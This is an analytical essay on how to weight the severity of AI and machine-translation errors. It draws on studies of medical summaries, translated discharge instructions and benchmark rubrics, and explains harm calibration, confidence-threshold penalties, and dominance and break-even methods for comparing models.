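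The seismology paper *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, by Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues, shows that the formula overstates b when the scale ends 2 points or less above the cut-off, and understates it when the steps are 0.2 or wider. Ministral-14B's cut-off is 1.5 points below the top of a scale with steps of 0.5, so both biases apply. If a model's true slope were 0.6 along the whole scale, the formula would give a b of 0.59 with a cut-off of 0.5, 0.70 with a cut-off of 2.5, and 0.81 with a cut-off of 3.0. A model can therefore get a higher b just because its cut-off is higher.

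De Arcangelis, Lippiello and Godano (2014) found in *Variability of the b value in the Gutenberg–Richter distribution* that b also depends on the cut-off for real earthquakes, first falling and then rising as the cut-off goes up. A single slope makes sense only if the number of events falls at a constant rate as their size increases, and Marzocchi and colleagues advise anyone whose data don't fit that pattern to explain what their b means. In *ERRORQUAKE*, a different curve fitted better than a constant rate of decline for 17 of the 21 models.

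The general finding holds up better than the example when every model is given the same cut-off. The researchers still found 22 pairs of models with clearly different slopes at a cut-off of 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5. At 3.0 they found only 2, probably because so few errors remain.

### Counting grave errors instead

Even with a common cut-off, b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises above it, not how many there are. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have similar values of b, but Llama-3.1-8B gave 39 answers that scored 3.0 or more and Qwen3-Next-80B gave 13, each out of about 4,000. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap. The researchers also predicted each model's number of grave errors from its b, and only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number.

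A simpler check is to count the answers that score 3.0 or more and test whether two models' counts differ by more than chance would produce. The researchers did this for every pair with nearly equal error rates and corrected for the large number of comparisons. They found significant differences in 58 pairs, about half, and in 76 pairs with a threshold of 2.5. This is the study's best evidence because it doesn't depend on a slope or on where the line starts.

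Some of the 58 pairs may still be artefacts of the grading. The largest gap visible in the main table is between Gemma-3-4B, with 371 answers at 3.0 or more, and Mistral-Small-24B, with 41. Their error rates are close, at 55.8% and 56.4%. But on the 4,000-question subset, Gemma-3-4B's error rate was 38.7%, while Mistral-Small-24B's was about the same as on the full set. Four other small models had similar increases in error rate from the subset to the full set.

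A likely reason is that the second grader often failed to score small models' answers. For example, only 95 of the 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, got two scores. If one grader gives 0 and the other gives 1, the average of 0.5 counts as an error, so having two graders raises the error rate. Averaging also pulls extreme scores towards the middle. A model with one grader per answer will therefore seem to make fewer but more severe errors.

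The five small models appear in about 27 of the pairs with nearly equal error rates. Even if all 27 were among the 58 significant pairs and were artefacts, about 30 significant pairs would remain. The comparison of Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-Next-80B is probably sound, because neither model's error rate changed much between the subset and the full set.

### Where the half steps come from

The graders were much less consistent than people. Two graders agreed with each other at 0.374 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more. By the formula in section seven, their average would have a reliability of about 0.54. The average of three people had a reliability of 0.85, which implies about 0.65 for one person, so one person was more reliable than two graders averaged. When the researchers used only the first grader's scores on the subset, the number of pairs with clearly different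 slopes fell from 30 to 7.

The graders were also too harsh. One expert reviewed 340 answers that had received a 2.0 and judged that a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Many of these were correct answers with caveats, or correct figures rounded differently from the reference. In a pilot with 100 answers, the graders caught every answer that the expert considered severe, but the expert considered only 18% of the answers they flagged at a threshold of 2.5 to be severe. The true numbers of grave errors may therefore be several times lower than those in the table.

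Harsh grading matters less for comparing models if the graders are equally harsh on all of them. The share of 2.0 scores that were too high ranged from 15% to 55% between models. This isn't strong evidence of unequal harshness, because the expert reviewed only 20 answers per model and chance alone would produce a range about that wide.

The ranking of models by b also depends on the number of levels. When the researchers reduced the nine levels to seven, the new ranking correlated at only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation fell to 0.16. They concluded that evaluators must use the full scale.

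The half steps seem a poor basis for a ranking, though. Neither the expert nor the graders used them much in the pilot, yet on the subset, Ministral-14B had more answers at 1.5 than at 2.0 (108 and 82 per 1,000). Phi-3.5-mini, whose answers mostly had one grader each, had 5 per 1,000 at 1.5 and 180 at 2.0. Most of the half-step scores therefore probably come from averaging two graders who disagreed, and merging levels removes much of the information that the ranking by b depends on.

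Translation schemes with three or four severity levels are too coarse for b. But counting grave errors requires only one dividing line, and merging levels on the same side of that line doesn't change the count. An evaluator who labels errors as minor, major or critical can compare two models by counting each model's errors at every level.

### Do larger models make graver errors?

The researchers compared b with model size for 14 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every word. When each model had its own cut-off, larger models tended to have a lower b, with a correlation of −0.56. When all the models shared a cut-off, larger models tended to have a higher b, with a correlation of 0.84 at a cut-off of 1.5 and 0.79 at a cut-off of 0.5.

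The researchers' explanation is that as severity increases, a larger model's ordinary errors become rarer more quickly, while its worst errors become rarer more slowly. The cut-offs may be a simpler explanation, because five of the six smallest models in the main results table have a cut-off of 3.0, where the formula overstates b the most. The counts also don't support the idea that larger models make worse errors. Errors that scored 3.0 or more made up 7% of Gemma-3-4B's total, compared with 0.8% of Mistral-Small-24B's, though the grading problem may exaggerate this difference.

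### Fabrications at the top of the scale

Three experts also sorted the errors in the 519 answers by cause. Among errors that scored 0.5 to 1.0, 71% were retrieval failures, in which the model recalled a fact wrongly, and none were fabrications. Among errors that scored 2.0 to 4.0, only 14% were retrieval failures and 39% were fabrications. The researchers concluded that severe errors differ from slight ones in kind and not just in degree.

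The scale partly guarantees this result because it defines 3.5 as a minor fabrication and 4.0 as a major one, so an invented court case gets the top score because it is invented. Part of the pattern may still be real, since the definitions of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 don't mention fabrication. But the scale doesn't measure harm. One of its examples of a 4.0 is a nonexistent book, which could easily do less harm than a wrong drug dose that scores 2.0.

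### Proprietary models and other evidence

*ERRORQUAKE* included no proprietary models, and the researchers dropped three reasoning models because a length limit cut off their answers. No other team seems to have repeated the test. The paper describes its scores and code as released, but its page on the research archive Zenodo holds only the PDF, so outsiders can't use that page to refit the slopes from individual scores.

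The comparison of o3 with GPT-4o in section two is one rough test on proprietary models, and it showed almost no difference in severity.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of medical advice, does include proprietary models. It tested AI systems on 100 cases based on real requests from doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variations. Physicians rated how much harm each possible recommendation, or its omission, could do, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters said so. In the 2026 version of the study, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

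Wu and colleagues didn't match models by overall error rate, so the models with more severe errors may just have made more errors of every kind. Comparing severe errors between models with similar error totals would be a much better test than b, because physicians graded the errors by harm.

The evidence from speech recognition has the same gap. In *HALAS* (2026), GPT-4o mini graded the severity of words that transcription systems had made up. It rated more than 38% of these hallucinations as severe for each of three systems, and mostly minor for three others. Its repeated verdicts agreed well (a kappa above 0.79), but that shows only that its grading was consistent. The comparison also doesn't hold the number of hallucinations constant.

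At the same accuracy, errors can also differ in whether they persist when someone rewords the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, persisted, while far more of those on the medical test Med-HALT appeared under only some wordings. A wrong dose that appears under every wording will reach more patients than one that appears under a few, even if both errors have the same severity grade.

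Some researchers measure frequency and severity separately. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports one figure for how often a model invents something about an image and another for how specific and confident the invention is. The second figure is closer to a measure of how misleading the invention is than of how much harm it does, but readers can at least see which figure has changed.

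## How can severity weights be tied to harm?

A severity weight reflects harm if it is proportional to the loss the error is expected to cause. That loss depends on whether readers notice the error, whether they act on it and what happens if they do. Medical researchers have asked clinicians how bad the consequences of an error could be, but they have rarely measured how many readers would notice it or act on it. Harm-based weights therefore still rely partly on guesses, but they are attempts to estimate harm, whereas researchers choose some other weights because they produce stable rankings.

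### From 5,000 dates per dose to less than one

The expected loss from an error is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = chance that it goes unnoticed × chance that someone then acts on it × cost if they do

*Harm calibration* means setting severity weights in proportion to this product. The 5-kilogram dose from section one then deserves almost no weight, because almost everyone would notice the error.

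The figures in this table are invented, but they show how far the weights can move.

| Error | Reader | Goes unnoticed | Reader acts on it | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Patient | 90% | 50% | $10,000 | $4,500 |
| 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Pharmacist | 2% | 50% | $10,000 | $100 |
| Wrong publication date | Curious reader | 90% | 2% | $50 | $0.90 |
| Wrong publication date | Patent lawyer | 20% | 50% | $50,000 | $5,000 |

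The wrong dose should count 5,000 times as much as the curious reader's wrong date if a patient reads it, and about 111 times as much if a pharmacist does. A patent lawyer may need the date to establish whether someone published an idea before a rival applied to patent it. The wrong date is slightly worse for that lawyer than the wrong dose is for the patient. None of these ratios is close to the 25 to 1 in section one's worked example.

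The difference between the patient and the pharmacist comes entirely from how likely each is to notice the error. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that users outside medicine often know enough to check what a chatbot tells them, while patients may not be able to judge medical advice.

A developer whose chatbot serves many kinds of people needs to average the loss across them. If 90% of the people who see the wrong dose are patients and 10% are pharmacists, the average loss is $4,060. If the shares are reversed, it is $540. The same error should therefore get a much higher weight in a public chatbot than in a tool for pharmacists.

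The formula also suggests a different way to treat the missing links that dominated Gemini's results in section two. Readers are less likely to discover that a claim is false when the answer has no links, so an evaluator could raise the weight of every false claim in such an answer instead of counting the missing link as another error.

### A severity of 5 isn't five times a severity of 1

Severity levels only rank errors as minor, major or critical. An evaluator could grade every error correctly and still have no reason to prefer weights of 1, 2 and 3 over 1, 5 and 25 or 1, 100 and 5,000.

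Splitting severity into several ratings doesn't solve this problem. Engineers do this in Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA), rating each way a system can fail by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. Eight experts drew up a list of failures, which had 14 entries in its final form, and reviewers applied it to 36 summaries for four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. After a second round, the reviewers agreed well on severity and detectability. Few other medical schemes rate whether anyone would notice the error.

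All three of its scales run from 1 to 5, and engineers commonly multiply such ratings to decide which failure to fix first. Suppose one error is rated 1 for frequency, 5 for severity and 1 for difficulty of detection, and another is rated 2 on all three. The products are 5 and 8, so the second error looks worse. But if each step on the scales represents a tenfold increase, the same ratings give 1 × 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which makes the first error ten times worse.

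To get meaningful ratios between severity weights, evaluators need more than labels like "severe". They can attach quantities to each level, such as the chance of an injury and its cost, or ask experts how many errors of one level they would accept to prevent a single error of another.

### When should a model keep quiet?

The most cleanly derived weight needs no severity labels. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI proposes that test questions instruct the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points.

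If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)c. This is above 0, the score for declining, only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). To make that break-even point equal to t, the penalty has to be

c = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75. This seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

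The table applies these penalties to the SimpleQA results from section one, where o4-mini gave 75 wrong answers per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 26.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −651 | −212 |

With any of the three penalties, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. The comparison is a little unfair, because these results come from an ordinary test, and a model told about the penalty might decline more often. But models may need special training to do this well. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for training models to follow stated thresholds, and cites an earlier attempt that failed to make models behave differently at different thresholds.

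The penalty reflects harm only if whoever chooses the confidence threshold bases it on harm. Suppose a correct dose is worth $50 to the reader because it saves a phone call. The patient's expected loss from a wrong dose, $4,500, is 90 times that benefit, so the model should answer only if it is more than 98.9% (90/91) confident. The pharmacist's expected loss is only twice the benefit, so the threshold falls to 67%.

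OpenAI considers penalties based on real-world harm ideal but impractical, because they would depend on the problem, the application and the users. It defends stated thresholds on the grounds that graders can apply them objectively even if the values are arbitrary. That is reasonable for testing whether a model declines to answer when it should, but it leaves open how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be in actual use.

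The penalty is the same however serious the error, and OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis doesn't distinguish errors of different magnitude. Test designers could set a threshold of 0.99 for questions about doses and 0.5 for trivia. But this would vary the weight only between questions, and a long answer can contain both a dose and a trivial date.

### Major errors in doctors' notes

Few researchers have tried to measure the harm that errors could do. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the possible harm from a model's mistakes.

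One of the larger attempts is the study of AI-written clinical summaries mentioned in section six, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). It tested 18 set-ups, mostly different ways of prompting GPT-4, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors checked every note against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

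| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true when comparing one error of each kind, but the notes had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a developer who worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place.

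Asgari and colleagues also report that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers. One set-up made 11 major errors in 25 notes and another made 2. For people, they cite a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues that found about 1 error and 4 omissions per note, but that study counted errors of every severity. Counting minor omissions, the two set-ups omitted 3.4 and 2.2 sentences per note, so their advantage over people is much smaller. In Asgari and colleagues' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

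Two of the researchers also assessed the risk of the major errors by combining likelihood and consequence, a method based on standards for medical devices. On the five-level consequence scale, the death of one patient counts as "major" and the deaths of several count as "catastrophic".

This resembles expected loss, except that the likelihood rating measures how often an error appears in the notes, not how often a doctor would miss it or act on it. The middle likelihood band runs from 10% to 60%, so two errors with the same rating can differ sixfold in frequency. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which uses such prompts in its product, so ratings by outsiders would be more convincing.

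*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) asked physicians to rate the extent and likelihood of harm separately. For 71 pairs of summaries in which one was better, they judged how much more harm the worse one could do. This comparison is sensible because an error matters only to the extent that a better summary would have prevented the harm. But the physicians rated likelihood as low, medium or high, without probabilities, so their ratings can't be used to calculate an expected loss.

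An average rating can also hide the most harmful errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. If 99 errors cost $1 each and one costs $10,000, a typical error is nearly harmless, but the $10,000 error accounts for almost all of the average loss of about $101.

### Anti-tank missiles and soybeans

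Hospital discharge instructions are useful for studying harm because patients follow them at home, often with nobody to ask. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), 20 bilingual volunteers judged 400 translated instructions. Google Translate preserved the meaning in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 55% of the Armenian ones.

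In one Armenian translation, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. In a Chinese translation, a warning about too much Coumadin, a blood thinner, became a warning about too much soybean. Both errors replace a drug with something unrelated. But no patient would follow the first translation, while someone could easily believe the second, give up soy and keep taking a dangerous amount of the blood thinner.

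Harm isn't proportional to the number of errors. Taira and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional translators found inaccuracies in 8% of Spanish and 19% of Chinese translations, and potential harm in 2% and 8% respectively. Inaccuracies were 2.4 times as common in Chinese, but potential harm was four times as common. Giving every inaccuracy the same weight would therefore understate the difference in potential harm between the two languages.

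*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections. Translators who didn't know the source of each translation rated its errors from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect). Ratings of 1 to 3, which include errors that only delay care, counted as clinically impactful. When the translators were unsure of the clinical impact, paediatricians decided.

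| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

The machine was a conventional translation program from Microsoft, not a language model, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. In a more recent pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reviewers found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable and flagged only one case, for regional vocabulary.

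In Chinese, 20 of the 34 professionally translated instructions contained at least one error rated as clinically impactful. Either professional translations disrupt care far more often than hospitals realise, or many of these errors would do no damage in practice. The second explanation is plausible because the scale takes little account of whether patients would notice an error. Its examples of errors that impair care include one where "changes in sensation" became "changes in poetry" in a list of what to expect after surgery.

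Rates of potential harm also vary widely between studies. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*. Both tools were least accurate in Russian, but even there at most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error, according to the review *Beyond translation*. In Martos and colleagues' study, the rate of clinically impactful errors per set of machine-translated instructions was 24% in Spanish and at least 82% in the other languages. Different tools and texts explain some of the gap, but the raters' thresholds for harm probably matter too.

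Harm ratings can reveal differences that average quality scores miss. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found similar average scores for ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate (3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5). Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in 3 of 12 translations, and ChatGPT-4 in none. A hospital choosing a tool would want to know about this difference, though with so few translations, chance could easily explain it.

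### Pooling judgements about medication errors

Hospitals developed scales for grading the harm from medication errors long before language models existed. Some classify errors by what happened to the patient. An index widely used in American hospitals runs from situations that could lead to an error, through errors that never reach the patient, to errors that contribute to a death. Such a scale records real outcomes, but a tenfold overdose gets a low grade if a nurse stops it in time.

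Other scales measure the harm an error could have caused. In a method from British hospital research, several health professionals independently score each error from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death), and the average is its severity score. Its developers included errors with known outcomes to check whether the scores matched, and recommended at least four judges. Averaging suits this task because a single person's score is unreliable, as with the clinicians' ratings in section seven.

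An evaluator could use the same procedure for chatbot errors, preferably mixing in a few old cases with known outcomes to check the judges. This would rank errors better than one person's labels, but the scores still wouldn't be weights. A score of 10 means death, and few people would say a death is only twice as bad as an injury with a score of 5. Someone would have to estimate the loss at several points on the scale before using the scores in a sum.

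*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used a harm scale based on one from the World Health Organization, with categories from no harm to death. A clinician graded 178 failures by an AI system that reviewed British patients' medication. The grades assumed that someone would carry out the system's recommendation without further review, which sets the chances of missing the error and acting on it to 100%. This makes sense for a worst-case analysis, but to get a weight for normal use, an evaluator would also need to know how often doctors accept a bad recommendation. The study also had only one clinician's grade for each failure, so it couldn't pool grades from several clinicians.

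### Risky words and physicians' points

Asking clinicians to grade every error is expensive, so some evaluators set the weights in advance. Doshi's February 2026 risk score for medical advice gives each risky phrase its own weight, and discouraging someone from seeking care counts more than a general expression of urgency. Doshi set the weights by hand, drawing on earlier literature, and describes them as relative severity, not calibrated estimates of harm.

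The score has one clear advantage over the translation formulas. It divides the total by 1 + log(1 + length) instead of by length, which makes a dangerous instruction much harder to hide in a long answer. Making a 100-token answer ten times as long with harmless text (a token is a word or part of one) lowers its score by about 29%, using natural logarithms. If the total were divided by length, the same padding would lower the score by 90%.

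But the score doesn't depend on whether the advice is correct. Doshi tested it on 200 invented patient questions, one of which describes hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath. Telling that patient to seek emergency care is good advice, yet it raises the risk score. The largest of three small, old models used urgent language in 34% of its answers, and the smallest in 0.5%. The score can't show which model gave safer advice.

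For each question in OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria that a good answer should meet or avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is its total points divided by the most it could have earned. Because these points reflect medical judgement about a particular question, they are better grounded than one set of weights for every situation.

The points still aren't expected losses. Because they are whole numbers, the most important criterion can count only ten times as much as the least important, so they can't represent a ratio of 25 to 1, let alone 5,000 to 1. Points are also given for useful explanations and other qualities of a good answer, so a thorough answer can regain the points it loses for a dangerous statement.

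### Planted overdoses that cost no points

A more serious problem is that an error loses points only if it affects one of the criteria listed in the question's *rubric*. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this problem occurs in three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. They had OpenAI's o3 answer the questions and another model insert a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study. A model grader then scored both versions against the same rubric.

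Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a pharmacist, checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. They said the error could have changed the diagnosis or treatment in 80% of their judgements. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs, and on 84% once the researchers excluded four types of error, such as overconfidence, that rarely change a treatment directly.

On all three benchmarks, the most common result was an unchanged score. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe version. With ties counted as half, HealthBench rubrics scored the original answer higher in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, did little better than guessing. Two other model graders also produced mostly ties on HealthBench, so the choice of grader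 doesn't explain the result.

HealthBench rubrics scored the original response above the version with an error in most pairs for only 3 of the 13 types of error. They often detected advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care, because physicians can anticipate that mistake when writing criteria. Wrong doses were among the errors detected least often, even though the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's treatment. If no criterion mentions the dose, a wrong dose has an effective weight of zero, however many points physicians would have given it.

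Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With added criteria for known types of error, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. They also had a model split answers into claims and search for evidence on each. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given the original answer and the altered version the same score, this method caught about 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

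The test used planted errors, and o3 might make different ones on its own. Still, it shows that severity weights are useful only if the scoring method can find unexpected errors. Checking every claim and then grading the false ones, as the translation schemes do with errors, seems a better basis for harm weights than a fixed list of criteria.

### Nobody followed the patients

The main objection to all these ratings is that the raters imagined the harm a text might cause rather than observing actual harm. Their ratings may be too high if they pictured the worst case and forgot that a patient can phone a pharmacist, or that a pharmacist can question a strange prescription. The ratings could also be too low if raters overlooked how often people follow a chatbot's advice without asking anyone. Without data on outcomes, nobody can tell which mistake is more common.

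Observed harm is also an imperfect basis for weights. Suppose a wrong dose injures one in 1,000 people who read it. A study that followed 1,000 readers would have a 37% chance of finding no injuries, and researchers might conclude that the error was harmless. They also can't ethically test a dangerous dose on patients. By the time enough injuries had occurred in ordinary use to estimate the risk, the model that caused them would probably be out of use. Expert ratings are a reasonable substitute as long as evaluators describe them as ratings and don't present a score as a count of injuries.

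Researchers can also safely replace some of the guesswork by showing people answers with planted errors, recording how many notice, asking what they would do next, and correcting the errors before anyone acts on them. In the section seven study of AI-drafted patient messages, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. If the pharmacist in this section's first example missed two thirds of wrong doses instead of 2%, the expected loss would rise from $100 to about $3,300. That 33-fold increase is larger than the 25-fold increase in penalty from regrading an error from minor to critical under MQM's default weights.

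## How can models be compared when the right weights are unknown?

Evaluators can often rank two models without settling the severity weights. If one model has no more errors than the other at or above each severity level, it does at least as well under any weights that rise with severity. If neither model has that advantage, evaluators can calculate the weight at which the two tie. Readers then only have to judge whether the true weight is higher or lower, which is much easier than naming it. The harm-based ratios in section nine, for example, ranged from just under 1 to 5,000. Chance is a harder problem than unknown weights, because a few grave errors can decide a weighted score.

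### Counting from the top down

Suppose minor, major and critical errors have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, none of them negative and none smaller than the one before. Let N₁ be the number of errors of any severity, N₂ the number that are major or worse, and N₃ the number that are critical. Every error costs at least w₁. Those that are major or worse cost a further w₂ − w₁, and critical ones a further w₃ − w₂ on top of that. So

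penalty = w₁N₁ + (w₂ − w₁)N₂ + (w₃ − w₂)N₃

For section three's sample of 3 minor, 2 major and 1 critical error, this gives 1 × 6 + 4 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 38 points, the same total as before.

None of the three multipliers can be negative, so if one model's N₁, N₂ and N₃ are all no larger than another's, each term in its weighted sum is no larger, and the sum is no larger either. Statisticians call this *dominance*. The proof works for any number of severity levels. If the samples differ in size, it also works with error rates instead of counts.

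The reverse also holds. If a model has more errors than its rival at or above even one severity level, it ranks behind when only errors at or above that level are counted, and such a cut-off is a valid set of weights. So if neither model dominates the other, the choice of weights can always decide which ranks higher.

A model can dominate another even if it makes more minor errors. In the Chinese–English data of Freitag and colleagues, one of the two human translations had 0.82 penalty points per segment for minor errors, more than any of the eight machine systems. But it had only 2.81 points for major errors, and the machines had at least 4.26. These figures already include the weight of 5, so dividing by 5 gives 0.56 major errors per segment for the human and at least 0.85 for the machines. Adding the minor errors gives 1.38 errors of any severity for the human and at least 1.64 for the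 machines. The human translation therefore wins under any rising weights. (These counts keep the researchers' special weights for garbled segments and minor punctuation errors.)

In the EBU study of news answers, the other three assistants all dominate ChatGPT. Each had a smaller share of answers with significant accuracy issues and a smaller share with accuracy issues of any kind. ChatGPT therefore ranks last in this sample under any weights that rise with severity. But its share of answers with any accuracy issue was only slightly higher than Gemini's (51.5% against 50.1%), so Gemini might not dominate ChatGPT in another sample.

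### The weight at which two models tie

Suppose Model D makes 12 minor errors and 1 major error, and Model E makes 4 minor and 3 major errors in the same number of answers. D has more errors overall (13 against 7) but fewer major ones, so neither dominates. If a minor error costs 1 point and a major error costs w, they tie when

12 + w = 4 + 3w

which gives w = 4. This is the *break-even weight*. With a weight of 5, D wins by 17 points to 19. With a weight of 3, E wins by 13 to 15. Choosing D means accepting eight extra minor errors to avoid two major ones, so someone who would accept more than four minor errors to avoid a major one should prefer D.

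The same calculation on the EBU's accuracy ratings gives a complete ranking of the four assistants at every weight. Here, an answer with "some issues" loses 1 point, and answers that journalists rated "don't know" lose none.

| Weight of a significant issue | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, ChatGPT |
| 1.2 to 2.1 | Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT |
| 2.1 to 2.9 | Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT |
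| Above 2.9 | Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, ChatGPT |

Gemini ranks third if every issue counts equally, but first if inaccuracies that could materially mislead readers count five times as much as those that wouldn't, which is the usual weighting in translation. It also ranks first at weights of 3 and 25, so anyone who thinks the misleading inaccuracies are at least three times as bad can put Gemini first without choosing an exact weight.

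But the break-even weight is only as reliable as the ratings. If journalists had graded ten of Gemini's 675 answers as "significant" instead of "some", the weight at which it ties with Perplexity would rise from 2.9 to 5.9, and Perplexity would lead at a weight of 5. Raters disagree about severity often enough that ten different grades would be a small change.

### eTranslation against Tencent

Two systems in Freitag and colleagues' English–German results had closer scores. eTranslation and Tencent came sixth and seventh of ten, with 2.33 and 2.35 penalty points per segment. eTranslation had 1.18 points for major errors and 1.16 for minor ones, and Tencent had 1.15 and 1.22. Dividing the major points by 5 and multiplying by a new weight shows how the systems would have scored under that weight. The table also includes Tohoku, the best machine system.

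| System | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 10 | Weight 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tohoku | 1.70 | 2.08 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| eTranslation | 1.87 | 2.34 | 3.52 | 4.70 |
| Tencent | 1.91 | 2.37 | 3.52 | 4.67 |

eTranslation leads Tencent at the published weight of 5, they tie at 10, and Tencent leads above that. Ten happens to be the weight that MQM recommended at the time, so the researchers' switch to 5 turned a tie into a narrow lead.

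The tie at 10 is approximate, because the published figures have only two decimals and rounding alone would allow a tie at any weight from about 6 to 17. The major and minor points also add up to slightly more than the published totals. Where the paper gives a system's punctuation penalty, the excess is roughly equal to it, so the minor column may count punctuation twice. Calculating the minor points as the total minus the major points puts the tie near 8.

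Tohoku had fewer major and fewer minor points than each of the six other machine systems, so it beats them under any positive weights. The same kind of dominance determines the order of about 17 of the 21 possible pairs of machine systems. Whether a major error counts for 5 or 10 therefore mostly affects the order of a few neighbours in the middle of the table.

### When two weights are unknown

If critical errors have their own weight, the combinations of weights at which two models tie form a line instead of a single number. Clinical trials have the same problem when outcomes range from full recovery to death. In *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing treatments under many different "grading keys" and showing the "tipping boundary" between keys that favour one treatment and those that favour the other.

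One of their examples compares two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for complicated urinary tract infections, with 374 patients in each group. The bad events short of death were treatment failure, infectious complications and serious side effects. In the doripenem group, 111 patients died or had at least one bad event, compared with 121 in the levofloxacin group. But 18 doripenem patients died or had at least two bad events, compared with 10 levofloxacin patients. Suppose a patient with one bad event counts as 1 point, and a patient who died or had more than one counts as w points. The totals are then 93 + 18w for doripenem and 111 + 10w for levofloxacin, which are equal when w is 2.25.

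Hamasaki and colleagues also recommend comparing groups without weights, using the probability that a random patient in one group does better than a random patient in the other, counting ties as half. Calculated from their figures, this probability is 51% in favour of doripenem. Yet anyone who thinks the worse outcomes are three times as bad as a single event should prefer levofloxacin. This method counts how often one patient does better than another but not by how much, and leaving that out is itself a judgement about severity.

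Another way to avoid weights is to compare critical errors first and look at major errors only if the models tie. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* describes the drawback of such rankings in heart trials, where no number of lesser events can outweigh one graver event. A model with one critical error would rank below a model with 500 major errors but no critical ones, so a single unlucky answer could decide the comparison.

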